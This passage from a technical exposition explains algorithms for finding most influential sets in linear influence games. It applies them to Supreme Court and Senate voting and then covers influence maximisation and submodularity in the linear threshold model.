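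After each assignment, the search calculates the range of total influence that each assigned node could receive. For node j, let K be the weighted sum of the actions assigned so far, and let U be the sum of the absolute values of the weights from unassigned nodes. The final weighted sum must lie between K − U and K + U. If K − U is above the threshold, node j must play +1, and if K + U is below the threshold, it must play −1. If node j has been assigned the opposite action, the search discards the partial assignment and every assignment that extends it.

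In the six-node example, suppose the search sets node 3 to +1 and then tries node 1 at −1. Node 3 could still receive anything from −3 to 1, and node 1 anything from 0 to 2, so there is no contradiction yet. The search then tries node 2. If node 2 plays +1, both of node 1's neighbours are at +1, so node 1 should not be at −1. If node 2 plays −1, node 3 can receive at most −1, so it should not be at +1. The search has ruled out 16 of the 64 outcomes by trying two values for node 2.

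Constraint propagation cuts the search further by working out what each assignment implies for the unassigned nodes. If nodes 1 and 3 are both at +1, node 2 cannot be at −1, so the search need not try it. Irfan and Ortiz adapted an existing method called NashProp, in which neighbours exchange tables like those in the tree algorithm until no entry changes. On a network with cycles, the remaining entries may not combine into a stable outcome, so the search has to continue. The shortcut that made the tree algorithm fast also keeps these tables quick to update.

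Large networks often have a small vertex separator, a set of nodes whose removal splits the network into separate pieces. The algorithm attaches a copy of the separator to each piece and treats the copied nodes as indifferent, so they can play either action. It then finds the stable outcomes of each piece, combines those that agree on the separator, and tests the combinations on the full network.

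In the six-node example, node 3 is a separator that splits the network into one piece with nodes 1, 2 and 3 and another with nodes 3, 4, 5 and 6. With node 3 free to play either action, each piece has four stable outcomes. For instance, nodes 1 and 2 can both play −1 while node 3 plays +1, because nodes 1 and 2 each have one neighbour playing −1 and one playing +1. Combining the outcomes that agree on node 3 gives eight candidates. Four fail the final test because node 3 plays a different action from nodes 1 and 2, and the other four are the stable outcomes of the whole game.

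Irfan and Ortiz find a separator by using standard software to look for a small set of links that connects the pieces, and then choosing nodes that cover those links. Ignoring some of the links gives a smaller separator and a faster search. The search may then miss some stable outcomes, but it never produces a false one, because the final test uses the whole network. On their model of the US Senate of 2007 to 2009, splitting the network cut the time to find every stable outcome from about 15 hours to seven.

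### Finding the smallest set

Once the stable outcomes are known, the remaining problem is to choose the smallest set of nodes that leaves only the desired outcome. In each undesired outcome, some nodes act differently than they do in the desired one, and a set rules out that outcome if it contains at least one of them. The set must therefore include at least one such node for every undesired outcome.

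Finding the smallest such set is the minimum hitting set problem. If the desired outcome in the six-node example is "all +1", the lists are:

| Undesired outcome | Nodes that differ from the desired outcome |
|---|---|
| Only nodes 1, 2 and 3 adopt | 4, 5, 6 |
| Only nodes 4, 5 and 6 adopt | 1, 2, 3 |
| Nobody adopts | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

A set must contain one node from the first list and one from the second, and any such set also contains a node from the third. This gives the same nine pairs as before.

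The minimum hitting set problem is NP-hard, but a greedy rule gives a reasonable answer. At each step, the rule fixes the node whose desired action eliminates the most remaining outcomes, and it stops when only the desired outcome is left. The six-node example starts with four outcomes. Fixing any node at +1 leaves two, so the first choice is a tie. If the rule picks node 1, fixing node 2 or 3 next eliminates nothing, but fixing node 4, 5 or 6 leaves one outcome.

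The greedy rule can also choose more nodes than necessary. Suppose six undesired outcomes remain. Node A's desired action rules out outcomes 1, 2 and 3, node B's rules out 4, 5 and 6, and node C's rules out 2, 3, 4 and 5. No other node rules out more than two. The greedy rule chooses C first because C rules out the most outcomes, but then needs two more nodes to rule out 1 and 6. A and B alone would have been enough.

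If a game has h stable outcomes, the greedy set is at most 1 + log h times as large as the smallest set. For the six-node example, this factor is about 2.4, using natural logarithms. For a game with 300,000 stable outcomes, roughly as many as in the Senate model, it is about 13.6, which is too loose to be very useful for a group of 100 people.

Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor better than some constant times log h for every list of outcomes. Irfan and Ortiz prove this by showing that any hitting set problem can be written as a list of outcomes with one desired outcome. But not every list can arise from a linear influence game. With three people, for example, no weights and thresholds make the stable outcomes exactly those with an even number of adopters. The limit therefore applies to methods that use only the list, and an algorithm that also used the weights might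 do better.

The greedy rule needs only the number of stable outcomes consistent with the choices made so far, not the full list. Computing that number is #P-complete, so the guarantee applies only after the counting, which is the harder part of the computation, has been done.

### Tests on random networks

Irfan and Ortiz tested their algorithms on random directed networks of 25 nodes, in which each possible link was present with probability one half. Each link had a weight of −1 with a given probability, called the flip probability, and +1 otherwise. For each flip probability, they generated 100 networks, found all the stable outcomes, and compared the greedy set with the smallest one.

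The share of games with no stable outcome peaked at about 5% at a flip probability of 0.5 and fell towards both extremes. The results below cover only games with at least one stable outcome.

| Flip probability | Average number of stable outcomes | Average size of smallest set | Average size of greedy set | Greedy set is smallest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 13.0 | 2.14 | 2.57 | 62% |
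| 0.5 | 14.4 | 2.09 | 2.47 | 66% |
| 0.75 | 28.8 | 2.48 | 3.02 | 51% |
| 1 | 195.0 | 3.95 | 4.72 | 37% |

With only positive weights, there were usually about two stable outcomes, and one person's choice was nearly always enough to tell them apart. Negative weights allowed many more stable outcomes, so it took more people to single one out. With only negative weights, the greedy set was the smallest possible in 37% of games, at most one person larger in 87%, and at most two larger in 99%. On average it was about 20% larger than the smallest possible set, whereas the theoretical guarantee for 195 outcomes allows it to be more than six times as large.

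The search was also fast, taking between 1.6 and 5.2 seconds on average, depending on the flip probability, to find every stable outcome among the roughly 33.5 million possible outcomes of a 25-node network. Each stable outcome tended to take more effort to find when stable outcomes were rarer. The search visited about 35,000 partial assignments per stable outcome when all the weights were positive, and about 1,900 when all were negative.

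Irfan and Ortiz also tried weights and thresholds of varying sizes, on random networks of 10 to 30 nodes. These games nearly always had just one or two stable outcomes, and sometimes none. The numbers in the table may therefore be large partly because the weights there are all the same size, which makes ties between opposing influences more common.

Many social networks have a few nodes with far more links than the rest. To imitate them, the researchers built networks of 20 to 50 nodes in which each new node linked to three existing ones, favouring those that already had many links. These networks split well at separators, which made the search easier. But when all the weights were negative, the number of stable outcomes grew exponentially with the size of the network, so any method that lists them all must become too slow as the networks grow, however well it prunes the search.

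## Influence estimated from votes in the Supreme Court and the Senate

The examples so far have assumed that the weights and thresholds are known. In a court or legislature, nobody can observe them, and the public record usually contains little more than the final votes. Honorio and Ortiz (2012) developed a way to estimate a linear influence game from such records in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*. Irfan and Ortiz used the estimated games to look for the most influential Supreme Court justices and US senators.

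### Learning weights from votes

The method uses only how everyone voted each time, without data on payoffs, who talks to whom, or who decided first. It searches for weights and thresholds that make many of the observed votes stable outcomes.

That goal alone is too easy to reach. If every weight and threshold is zero, everyone is always indifferent, so all 2ⁿ outcomes are stable. This game accounts for every possible vote but gives no reason to expect one result more than another.

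Honorio and Ortiz therefore look for a game with many of the observed votes among its stable outcomes but few other stable outcomes. They assume that a vote is a stable outcome with probability q, that all stable outcomes are equally likely, and that all unstable ones are too. If the game has N stable outcomes, the probability of a particular result is

q/N if the result is stable, and (1 − q)/(2ⁿ − N) if it is not.

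The best game is the one that makes the observed votes most probable. Suppose the six-node network holds ten votes, and nine end in one of its four stable outcomes. With q = 0.9, each stable outcome has a probability of 0.225, and each of the other 60 outcomes has a probability of about 0.002. With all-zero weights, every outcome has a probability of 1/64, or about 0.016. The game with four stable outcomes fits much better because those outcomes make up nine tenths of the data but only a sixteenth of the possibilities.

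For large groups, N takes too long to compute. Honorio and Ortiz prove that if each player's weights and threshold are random and independent of other players', then under fairly broad conditions the expected share of outcomes that are stable is at most (3/4)ⁿ. For 100 voters, that is about three in ten trillion. They therefore leave N out of the calculation and concentrate on making the observed votes stable. Estimated weights are not random, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that N will be small. But most of the games they estimated for the Senate had between 100,000 and a million stable outcomes, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

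A vote is stable if xᵢfᵢ, the payoff from the choice that voter i made, is not negative for anyone. The version of the method that did best in most of their tests minimises

(1/m) Σ log(1 + Σ exp(−xᵢfᵢ)) + ρ Σ |wⱼᵢ|,

where m is the number of votes, the first sum runs over the votes, the second over the voters, and the third over the links. The first term is large when people vote against the influence on them. All-zero weights no longer give the best value, because the first term keeps falling as the payoffs rise above zero. The second term penalises large weights and sets many of the weaker ones to exactly zero, which leaves a network with fewer links. Honorio and Ortiz choose the size of the penalty, ρ, by testing the game on votes that they did not use to estimate it.

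They also tried a simpler version, which runs a separate logistic regression for each person to predict that person's vote from everyone else's. Its weights are easier to interpret. The weight from one senator to another measures how much the first senator's vote helps predict the second's when all the other votes are known.

In tests on artificial data from a four-player game, the method recovered the stable outcomes perfectly from 50 votes when 90% of votes were stable. However, votes can't always determine the weights. Honorio and Ortiz give three games, each with three players, positive weights and all thresholds at zero. In the first, player 1 influences player 2, who influences player 3. In the second, player 1 influences both of the others, and in the third, everyone influences everyone. The three games fit any set of votes equally well because they have the same two stable outcomes,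 everyone at +1 and everyone at −1.

They also have the same most influential sets, since any one player's choice is enough to tell the two outcomes apart. In the first game, those players include player 3, who influences nobody.

### The Supreme Court

Irfan and Ortiz studied the nine justices who served together from 1994 to 2004, using 971 votes. They recorded a justice's vote as "yes" if the justice sided with the majority and "no" if the justice dissented, so nine "yes" votes mean a unanimous decision, whichever side won the case.

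Two voting patterns were especially common. The justices were unanimous 438 times, and in another 85 cases Rehnquist, O'Connor, Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas outvoted Stevens, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer by 5 to 4.

The estimated game has 589 of the 971 votes (61%) among its stable outcomes, but 523 of those 589 follow the two common patterns. Of the 448 votes that followed any other pattern, only 66 are stable outcomes of the game.

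For a unanimous "yes", a most influential set consists of Scalia or Thomas and any one of Breyer, Souter, Ginsburg and Stevens. As with the two triangles, the set must include a member from each side. If Kennedy is counted as a moderate between four conservatives and four liberals, the estimated game has negative weights only between justices from different camps.

For the 5–4 split, any one of the four liberals is a most influential set. If Stevens dissents and the outcome is stable, the other three liberals must also dissent and the remaining five justices must form the majority. It seems odd to call Stevens the most influential justice in a decision he loses. An observer can infer from his dissent what kind of case the court is deciding, but the dissent need not have changed anyone's mind. The inference is also sometimes wrong, because liberals sometimes dissented in other combinations,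 which were not stable outcomes of the game.

### The Senate

The estimated game for the 101st Congress (1989–1991) has 936 of the 9,900 possible links among the 100 senators, and the one for the 110th (2007–2009) has 762. Irfan and Ortiz found 143,601 stable outcomes in the first game and 310,608 in the second.

Honorio and Ortiz's data for the 110th Congress contain 215 votes, so almost none of the 310,608 stable outcomes appear in them. Without further information, the game's prediction for the next vote is the whole list of stable outcomes. The prediction becomes useful once an observer knows how some of the senators will vote.

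Irfan and Ortiz used their greedy rule to find senators whose "yes" votes leave a unanimous "yes" as the only stable outcome:

| Congress | Size of set | Democrats and allies | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101st | 5 | Rockefeller, Sarbanes | Thurmond, Symms, Dole |
| 110th | 6 | Kerry, Rockefeller, Lautenberg | Bennett, Sessions, Enzi |
| 112th | 10 | Reid, Inouye, Hagan, Reed, Sanders | Johnson, Collins, Crapo, DeMint, Barrasso |

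Every set includes senators from both parties, and the set for the 101st Congress contains none of the senators with the most links. For a unanimous "no" in the 112th Congress, the rule also selected ten senators, but only Reed, Crapo and DeMint appear in both groups.

Irfan and Ortiz note that the larger set in the 112th Congress fits the common view that the Senate had become more polarised. That view may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because the greedy rule can choose more people than necessary, and they report checking that the set is as small as possible only for the 101st Congress. The size of the set also depends on how many stable outcomes the game has, which can change with the number of votes in the data and the penalty on the weights.

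They also adapted a greedy method that computer scientists use to choose where to start a cascade. Every senator starts at "no". The method forces a "yes" from the senator whose switch would bring over the most others, and the senators not yet forced then respond. It repeats this until all 100 senators vote "yes", then checks whether it can drop any of those it forced.

For the 110th Congress, both methods produced sets of six senators, most of them the same. None of the sets the first method could choose was a possible result of the cascade method, but each became one when Irfan and Ortiz added Alexander of Tennessee. They don't explain why the results are so similar. The overlap doesn't confirm that these senators are influential, since both methods use the same estimated weights.

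### Filibusters

A party leader rarely needs a unanimous Senate, since 60 votes are enough to end a filibuster, in which a senator delays a bill by holding the floor indefinitely.

In the game for the 110th Congress, 15,288 of the 310,608 stable outcomes have at least 60 "yes" votes and the support of most Democrats. Irfan and Ortiz looked for a group of senators, with no unnecessary members, whose "yes" votes rule out all other stable outcomes and keep as many of these 15,288 as possible.

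If the greedy method's trio of Brown, Roberts and Graham all vote "yes", 1,500 of the desired outcomes remain. An exhaustive search found that the best trios, Craig of Idaho and Dole of North Carolina with either Brown or Kerry, leave 1,728. Even the best trio's support is far from essential, since at least one of the three votes "no" in almost nine out of ten of the desired outcomes. If the bill instead needs the support of most Republicans, 10,029 outcomes qualify, and the best trio (Bennett, Sessions and Conrad) leaves only 138 of them.

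The same approach identifies groups that can keep a filibuster going. If McCain, McConnell, Coburn and Hutchison all vote "no", 9,681 stable outcomes remain, and none has 60 "yes" votes.

The cascade approach gave quite different results here. No group of three senators held at "yes" produced 60 votes. Only 1,189 of the roughly 3.9 million groups of four did so with the support of most Democrats, and nearly half of those led to unstable outcomes.

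### Influence or similarity

McConnell led the Senate Republicans at the time. When he and three Republican colleagues oppose a bill, most of their party would probably oppose it even without their influence.

This can be misleading. Suppose three senators have identical views and never speak to one another. Each votes according to those views, so they always vote together. The learning method would give them positive weights on one another, and any one of them would be a most influential set. But if a lobbyist persuaded one of them to switch, the other two would have no reason to follow.

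This is an example of confounding, in which a common cause makes one thing appear to cause another. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes two forms of it that are nearly universal in social networks. One is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. In the paper's example, two students, Pat and Lee, become friends because both have recently been injured, and the injuries also affect their weight. Someone who doesn't know about the injuries may conclude that one friend's weight affected the other's. The second form is a shared environment. People with ties often live or work in similar conditions, which can affect them all in the same way.

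Researchers could measure the common causes and adjust for them, but they would first have to know which traits matter, and collecting data on all of them is expensive. Existing network data seldom include enough of these traits.

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) showed that it is in general impossible to separate similarity between linked people, influence between them, and the effects of their own traits without strong assumptions about how the process works or which traits the data cover.

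Shalizi and Thomas also showed with simple examples that a difference between two people's weights on each other can't identify causal effects. It might seem that it could, because two people are equally similar to each other and similarity would not appear to explain unequal weights. In the Supreme Court game, for example, Justice Scalia's weight on Justice Thomas is larger than Justice Thomas's weight on him, but this is not evidence that Justice Thomas followed Justice Scalia.

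The problem is arguably worse for the Senate than for a study of friends. A study of friends starts with a record of who is friends with whom, but the Senate network is estimated entirely from the votes it is supposed to explain. All the senators also vote on the same bill at the same time, so the bill's content is a common cause of every vote.

Many of the findings therefore have more than one explanation. Honorio and Ortiz estimated games for the Congresses from 1989 to 2010 and found that weights were larger within parties than between them, and that the weights between parties fell over time. Senators may have stopped listening to the other party, or the two parties' views may have moved apart.

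Missing links are also hard to interpret. In the game for the 110th Congress, Biden, Clinton, McCain and Obama have very few links to others. Honorio and Ortiz suggest that the four were busy running for president and that their influence passed through other senior senators. Honorio and Ortiz's decision to count abstentions as "no" votes may also contribute. If the abstentions include votes that the candidates missed while campaigning, the candidates' recorded votes would be of little help in predicting anyone else's.

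Honorio and Ortiz write that their method cannot identify the true network of direct influences, and that testing individual weights would take controlled experiments. They aim to predict final votes, so the reason senators vote alike matters less. If Kerry's vote reliably matches those of 20 colleagues, knowing it helps an observer predict theirs, whether they follow him or merely agree with him.

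The reason matters to anyone who wants to change the result. Irfan and Ortiz suggest using their model to plan a campaign against smoking, by changing the thresholds of a few people and predicting how many others would quit. Those predictions would be reliable only if the weights measured real influence.

### Adding ideology to the model

One way to reduce the problem is to include the most obvious common cause, political ideology. Irfan and Gordon (2018), in *The Power of Context in Networks*, combined the linear influence game with the ideal point model, which political scientists use to place legislators on a scale from left to right. In their version, the influence on senator i is

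fᵢ = Σ wⱼᵢxⱼ + pᵢa − bᵢ,

where pᵢ is the senator's position and a is the position of the bill, both negative on the left and positive on the right. A bill on the senator's own side of the scale lowers the threshold for voting "yes", and a bill on the other side raises it.

Irfan and Gordon set Warren and Sanders at −4 and Cruz and Shelby at +4 to fix the direction of the scale. On a climate amendment with a position of about −3.7, ideology adds 14.8 to the influence on Warren and subtracts 14.8 from the influence on Cruz. On a procedural motion with a position of about −0.03, ideology changes the influence on each of them by only 0.12, so their colleagues can matter more.

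They estimated the model from 308 votes in the 114th Senate (2015–2017) and tested it on another 145. A new bill's position is unknown before the vote, so they used the position of the earlier bill with the most similar list of subjects. This is a rough guess, since a bill to expand a programme and a bill to abolish it could have the same subjects.

On a bill to approve the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which passed 62 to 36, the new model had a single stable outcome, which matched the votes of 91 senators. On the climate amendment, which failed 49 to 50, it also had a single stable outcome, which matched the votes of 92. The plain influence game had 287,400 stable outcomes, and the typical one matched 50 senators on each vote. On the procedural motion, which passed 84 to 12, the new model had 3,242 stable outcomes.

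The plain game is a weak baseline because it has no information about the bill and makes the same predictions every time. Party membership is a stronger one. The Senate had 54 Republicans, and predicting that all of them would vote for the pipeline and everyone else against it would have been right for roughly 90 senators. On that vote, the model did little better than this rule, which ignores influence.

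Adding ideology also changed who counts as influential. In the new model, four senators, such as Carper, Schumer, Peters and Cruz, were enough to secure a unanimous "yes", compared with nine in the plain game. But on a bill like Keystone XL, no group could do so, because the only stable outcome is a split vote.

The model doesn't fully separate influence from ideology, because it estimates both from the same votes. Irfan and Gordon report that changing its penalties on the weights and on the ideological terms can turn it into nearly a pure ideology model or a pure influence model. They chose penalties that predicted other votes fairly well, gave plausible ideological positions, and kept the network below 1,200 links, partly so that they could compute the stable outcomes. These choices therefore partly determine how much of the senators' agreement the model attributes to influence.

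A single left-right scale also leaves out other reasons to agree. Phillips, Irfan and Ostertag-Hill allow for some of them in *Spheres of legislation* by estimating a separate network for each broad subject, such as defence or finance. Two senators from oil-producing states may still both support a pipeline because it would bring jobs to their states, and a model without that information could wrongly count their agreement as influence.

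## Influence as expected spread in the linear threshold model

A marketer with k free samples wants to choose the k first adopters, or seeds, with the largest spread, which is the expected number of people who have adopted when the cascade ends. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos called this problem influence maximisation in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (2003), and they expanded their analysis in a 2015 journal article with the same title.

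### Two cascade models

In the linear threshold model, the link from node j to node i has an influence weight wⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weights on the links into any node add up to at most 1. Each node has a random threshold, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The seeds adopt first. At each step, a node that has not yet adopted does so if the total weight from its neighbours that have already adopted is at least its threshold. Adoption is permanent, so in a network of n nodes the cascade ends after at most n − 1 steps.

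The thresholds are random because a planner rarely knows how much persuasion each person needs. The spread of a seed set S, written σ(S), is therefore an average over all possible thresholds. Every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so a node whose adopting neighbours have a total weight of 0.3 has a 30% chance of having a threshold low enough to adopt. Thresholds that are fixed and known lead to a different and harder problem, which a later section covers.

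Kempe and colleagues also studied the independent cascade model, in which a person who has just adopted gets one chance to persuade each neighbour who has not, and each link has its own probability of success. Suppose a person has two neighbours, each with a weight of 1/2 in the linear threshold model and a success probability of 1/2 in the independent cascade model. If one neighbour adopts, the person adopts with probability 1/2 in both models. If both do, the person is certain to adopt in the linear threshold model, because the total weight is 1. In the independent cascade model the probability is 3/4, because both attempts fail with probability 1/4.

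### One random link per node

Whether a node adopts can depend on thresholds all over the network, which makes spread hard to analyse directly. The central step in Kempe and colleagues' analysis is to replace the thresholds with random links. Before the cascade starts, each node i picks at most one of its incoming links. It picks the link from node j with probability wⱼᵢ, and no link with the remaining probability. A node then adopts if a chain of picked links leads to it from a seed. This process produces each possible final set of adopters with the same probability as the linear threshold model.

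To see why, suppose a node has not adopted although some of its neighbours have, and let a be the total weight from those neighbours. Because the node has not adopted, its threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between a and 1. If new adopters add a weight of b, they push the node over its threshold with probability b/(1 − a).

In the random-link process, suppose we reveal each node's pick only as needed. If a node has not yet adopted, its picked link does not come from an earlier adopter. Links from earlier adopters had total probability a, so the probability that the picked link comes from a new adopter is also b/(1 − a). Nodes draw their thresholds independently in one process and pick their links independently in the other. Both processes start from the same seeds and have the same adoption probabilities at every step, so they produce the same distribution over final sets of adopters.

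For example, suppose node 4 in the six-node network gives each of its three neighbours a weight of 1/3. If node 3 adopts and node 4 does not follow, node 4's threshold must be above 1/3. If node 5 adopts next, node 4 follows with probability (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. In the other process, node 4 did not pick the link from node 3, so it is equally likely to have picked either of the other two, and the probability that it picked the link from node 5 is also 1/2.

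### Spread in the six-node example

Suppose each node in the six-node network is influenced equally by all its neighbours, so that each incoming link has a weight of 1 divided by the node's degree. The weight is then 1/2 for links into the outer nodes and 1/3 for links into the bridge nodes.

*Limitations of Greed* (Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu, 2020) describes a backward random walk that makes the spread easy to work out by hand. The walk starts at a node and keeps moving to a randomly chosen neighbour. The probability that the starting node adopts is the probability that the walk reaches a seed before returning to a node it has already visited. Each move reveals the current node's randomly selected incoming link.

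Suppose node 3 is the only seed. A walk from node 1 goes straight to node 3 with probability 1/2, or to node 2 and then node 3 with probability 1/4, so node 1 adopts with probability 3/4, as does node 2. A walk from node 4 has to go straight to node 3, because nodes 5 and 6 only lead back to node 4, so node 4 adopts with probability 1/3. A walk from node 5 reaches node 4 with probability 3/4, either directly or through node 6, and then reaches node 3 with probability 1/3, so node 5 adopts with probability 1/4, as does node 6. Adding these probabilities to 1 for the seed gives an expected spread of 10/3.

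The table gives each node's probability of adopting for this seed and several other choices.

| Seeds | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 31/12 ≈ 2.58 |
| {3} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |
| {3, 4} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 5 |
| {3, 6} | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 | 31/6 ≈ 5.17 |
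| {1, 6} | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 29/6 ≈ 4.83 |

A bridge node and an outer node from the other triangle have a larger expected spread than the two bridge nodes, even though the bridge nodes are the two best single seeds. If node 3 is already a seed, node 4 has a one in three chance of adopting anyway, so a sample given to node 4 is partly wasted. Node 6 is less likely to adopt without a sample, and it influences node 4 as well as node 5.

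All three pairs in the table were most influential sets when each node's best response was to match the majority of its neighbours, but their expected spreads differ. Irfan and Ortiz point out that {1, 6} does not maximise the spread of the behaviour.

### Diminishing returns

In the example, node 6 has a spread of 31/12 on its own but adds only 11/6 to the spread of node 3. Node 4 has a spread of 10/3 on its own and adds 5/3. Spread in the linear threshold model always has diminishing returns of this kind. In symbols, if S is contained in T and v is outside T, then

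σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T).

A function with this property is submodular. The proof starts by fixing the link that each node picks. Each seed then reaches a fixed set of nodes, and the final adopters are the nodes that at least one seed reaches. A new seed adds the nodes it reaches that no earlier seed reaches. If there are more earlier seeds, the number of nodes it adds either stays the same or falls.

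Suppose, for instance, that node 1 picks the link from node 3, node 2 from node 1, node 3 from node 4, node 4 from node 5, node 5 from node 6, and node 6 from node 4. Node 3 then reaches itself and nodes 1 and 2, so adding it to an empty seed set produces three adopters. If node 1 is already a seed, nodes 1 and 2 have already adopted, so node 3 adds only itself. If node 4 is already a seed, every node has already adopted, so node 3 adds nothing.

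This is one of 144 equally likely combinations of picks, and diminishing returns hold in each of them. The expected spread σ is the average of the spread over all the combinations. Averaging preserves diminishing returns, so σ is submodular too. It is also monotone, since an extra seed never reduces it.

The argument has to go through random links because diminishing returns can fail for a particular draw of the thresholds. If node 2 draws a threshold of 0.8, it adopts only after nodes 1 and 3 both have. Seeding node 3 may then lead node 2 to adopt if node 1 is already a seed, but not otherwise. These increasing returns cancel out only when spread is averaged over the thresholds, so they still complicate algorithms that estimate spread by simulating thresholds. *Efficient Algorithms for Influence Maximization in General Models and Observed Cascades* (Spaeh, Haris and colleagues, 2026) had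 to develop a new analysis for a faster seed-selection method because the original proof relied on exact values with diminishing returns.

### The greedy guarantee

The greedy algorithm starts with no seeds and repeatedly adds the node that raises the spread most, until it has k seeds. Its guarantee comes from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher's general theorem about monotone submodular functions.

Let OPT be the spread of the best set of k seeds, and let S be the set the algorithm has chosen so far, with spread σ(S). Adding all k of the best seeds to S would bring the spread to at least OPT, because extra seeds never reduce it. The total gain would therefore be at least OPT − σ(S). If we added these seeds one at a time, each would add no more than if it were added directly to S, because of diminishing returns. At least one of them would therefore add at least (OPT − σ(S))/k if the algorithm chose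 it next. The algorithm chooses the node with the largest gain, so its next choice adds at least this much.

Each step thus closes at least a fraction 1/k of the remaining gap to OPT. After k steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ times OPT, so

σ(greedy set) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × OPT.

The greedy algorithm guarantees at least 75% of the best possible spread for two seeds and about 70% for three. As the number of seeds k grows, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below it. In the six-node example, the algorithm exceeds its guarantee and finds the best pair by choosing a bridge node and then an outer node from the other triangle.

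The algorithm uses the expected spread of each set it considers, which Kempe and colleagues estimate by averaging over many simulated cascades. A number of simulations proportional to (n²/ε²) log(1/δ) is enough to bring an estimate within a relative error of ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Small errors in the estimates lower the guarantee only slightly below 1 − 1/e, and the gap shrinks with more simulations.

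Schoenebeck and colleagues show that the bound for the greedy algorithm cannot be improved for the linear threshold model on directed networks, because on some of these networks the algorithm does no better than the bound. In undirected networks where each node weights its neighbours equally, as in the six-node example, the algorithm does slightly better. The improvement is at least of order 1/k³ and at most of order 1/k^0.2, where k is the number of seeds, so it vanishes as k grows. They contrast this with Khanna and Lucier's result that the greedy algorithm beats the bound by a fixed amount in the independent cascade model on undirected networks.

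### Why exact answers are hard

Finding the best seed set exactly is NP-hard. Kempe and colleagues prove this with the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some set of k nodes includes at least one end of every link in an undirected network. As in the six-node example, they set each weight to 1 divided by the degree of the node being influenced.

If the seeds form a vertex cover, every other node has only seeds as neighbours. The weights from these neighbours sum to 1, which reaches any threshold, so everyone adopts. If the seeds miss both ends of some link, each of those two nodes may pick the link from the other, and then neither adopts. A set of k seeds therefore has a spread of n exactly when it is a vertex cover. In the six-node network, a vertex cover needs two nodes from each triangle, so guaranteeing that everyone adopts takes four seeds, such as nodes 1, 3, 4 and 5.

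In the independent cascade model on directed networks, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum expected spread, so the greedy algorithm is essentially the best possible. Schoenebeck and colleagues cite a weaker hardness result for the linear threshold model on undirected networks. It only rules out guaranteeing more than some constant fraction less than 1, so another method could still do better than 63%.

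Calculating the spread of a seed set is also hard. Chen, Yuan and Zhang (2010) proved in *Scalable Influence Maximization in Social Networks under the Linear Threshold Model* that it is #P-hard even with a single seed. Since each node picks at most one incoming link, at most one chain of picked links can lead from the seed to a given node. The probability that the node adopts is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all paths from the seed to that node that never visit a node twice, where the probability of a path is the product of its weights. In the six-node example, the paths from node 3 to node 5 are 3–4–5, with probability 1/6, and 3–4–6–5, with probability 1/12, which add up to the 1/4 found earlier.

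If every link has the same weight w, a path with i links contributes wⁱ. The spread is then β₀ + β₁w + β₂w² + ..., where βᵢ is the number of such paths with i links. If we could calculate the spread quickly, we could repeat the calculation for enough values of w to solve for these numbers. That would count the paths in the network, which is #P-hard.

Expected spread is easy to calculate if no chain of directed links returns to its starting point. Each node's probability of adopting is then the weighted sum of its neighbours' probabilities, and the whole calculation takes time proportional to the size of the network. If the network has cycles, this method counts some influence twice. With node 3 as the seed, it gives p₁ = 1/2 + p₂/2 for node 1 and p₂ = 1/2 + p₁/2 for node 2, so both would be certain to adopt, but the correct probability for each is 3/4. The error arises because node 2's adoption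 raises node 1's probability in the equations even when node 2 could only have adopted because of node 1. Chen and colleagues used the cycle-free case to build one of the faster methods that the next section describes.

### Other adoption rules

The general threshold model allows for neighbours' influence that doesn't simply add up. Each node i has a function fᵢ(A), which takes the set A of neighbours who have adopted and returns a number between 0 and 1. The function is 0 when no neighbour has adopted and never falls when another one does. The node draws a random threshold as before and adopts once fᵢ(A) reaches it. The independent cascade model is a special case. If each adopting neighbour succeeds in influencing the node with probability p, the function is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, where m is the number of neighbours who have adopted.

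Kempe and colleagues conjectured that if every node's function is submodular, so that each further neighbour adds less to the pressure on the node, then the spread over the whole network is also submodular. *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (Mossel and Roch, 2009) proved this, extending the greedy algorithm's guarantee to all such functions.

They could not simply reuse the random-link argument. In an example from Kempe and colleagues, a node has four neighbours. The first two to adopt each persuade it with probability 1/2, and later ones have no effect, so the node adopts with probability 1/2 if one neighbour has adopted and 3/4 if two or more have. Suppose the node instead picked a random set of neighbours in advance and adopted if any of them did. Two neighbours are as effective as all four, so every non-empty set would have to include at least one of any two neighbours,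 and therefore at least three of the four. The node would have to pick a non-empty set with probability 3/4 but a set containing any given neighbour with probability 1/2, so each of the four possible trios would need a probability of 1/4. Those add up to 1, but the node must pick the empty set with probability 1/4.

Mossel and Roch's proof compares cascades that start from two seed sets, A and B, with cascades that start from their union and their intersection. They link the random thresholds in the four cascades so that two things hold. Everyone who adopts in the cascade from the intersection also adopts in the cascades from A and from B, and everyone who adopts in the cascade from the union adopts in at least one of those two. It follows that

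σ(A) + σ(B) ≥ σ(A ∪ B) + σ(A ∩ B),

which is another way to state diminishing returns.

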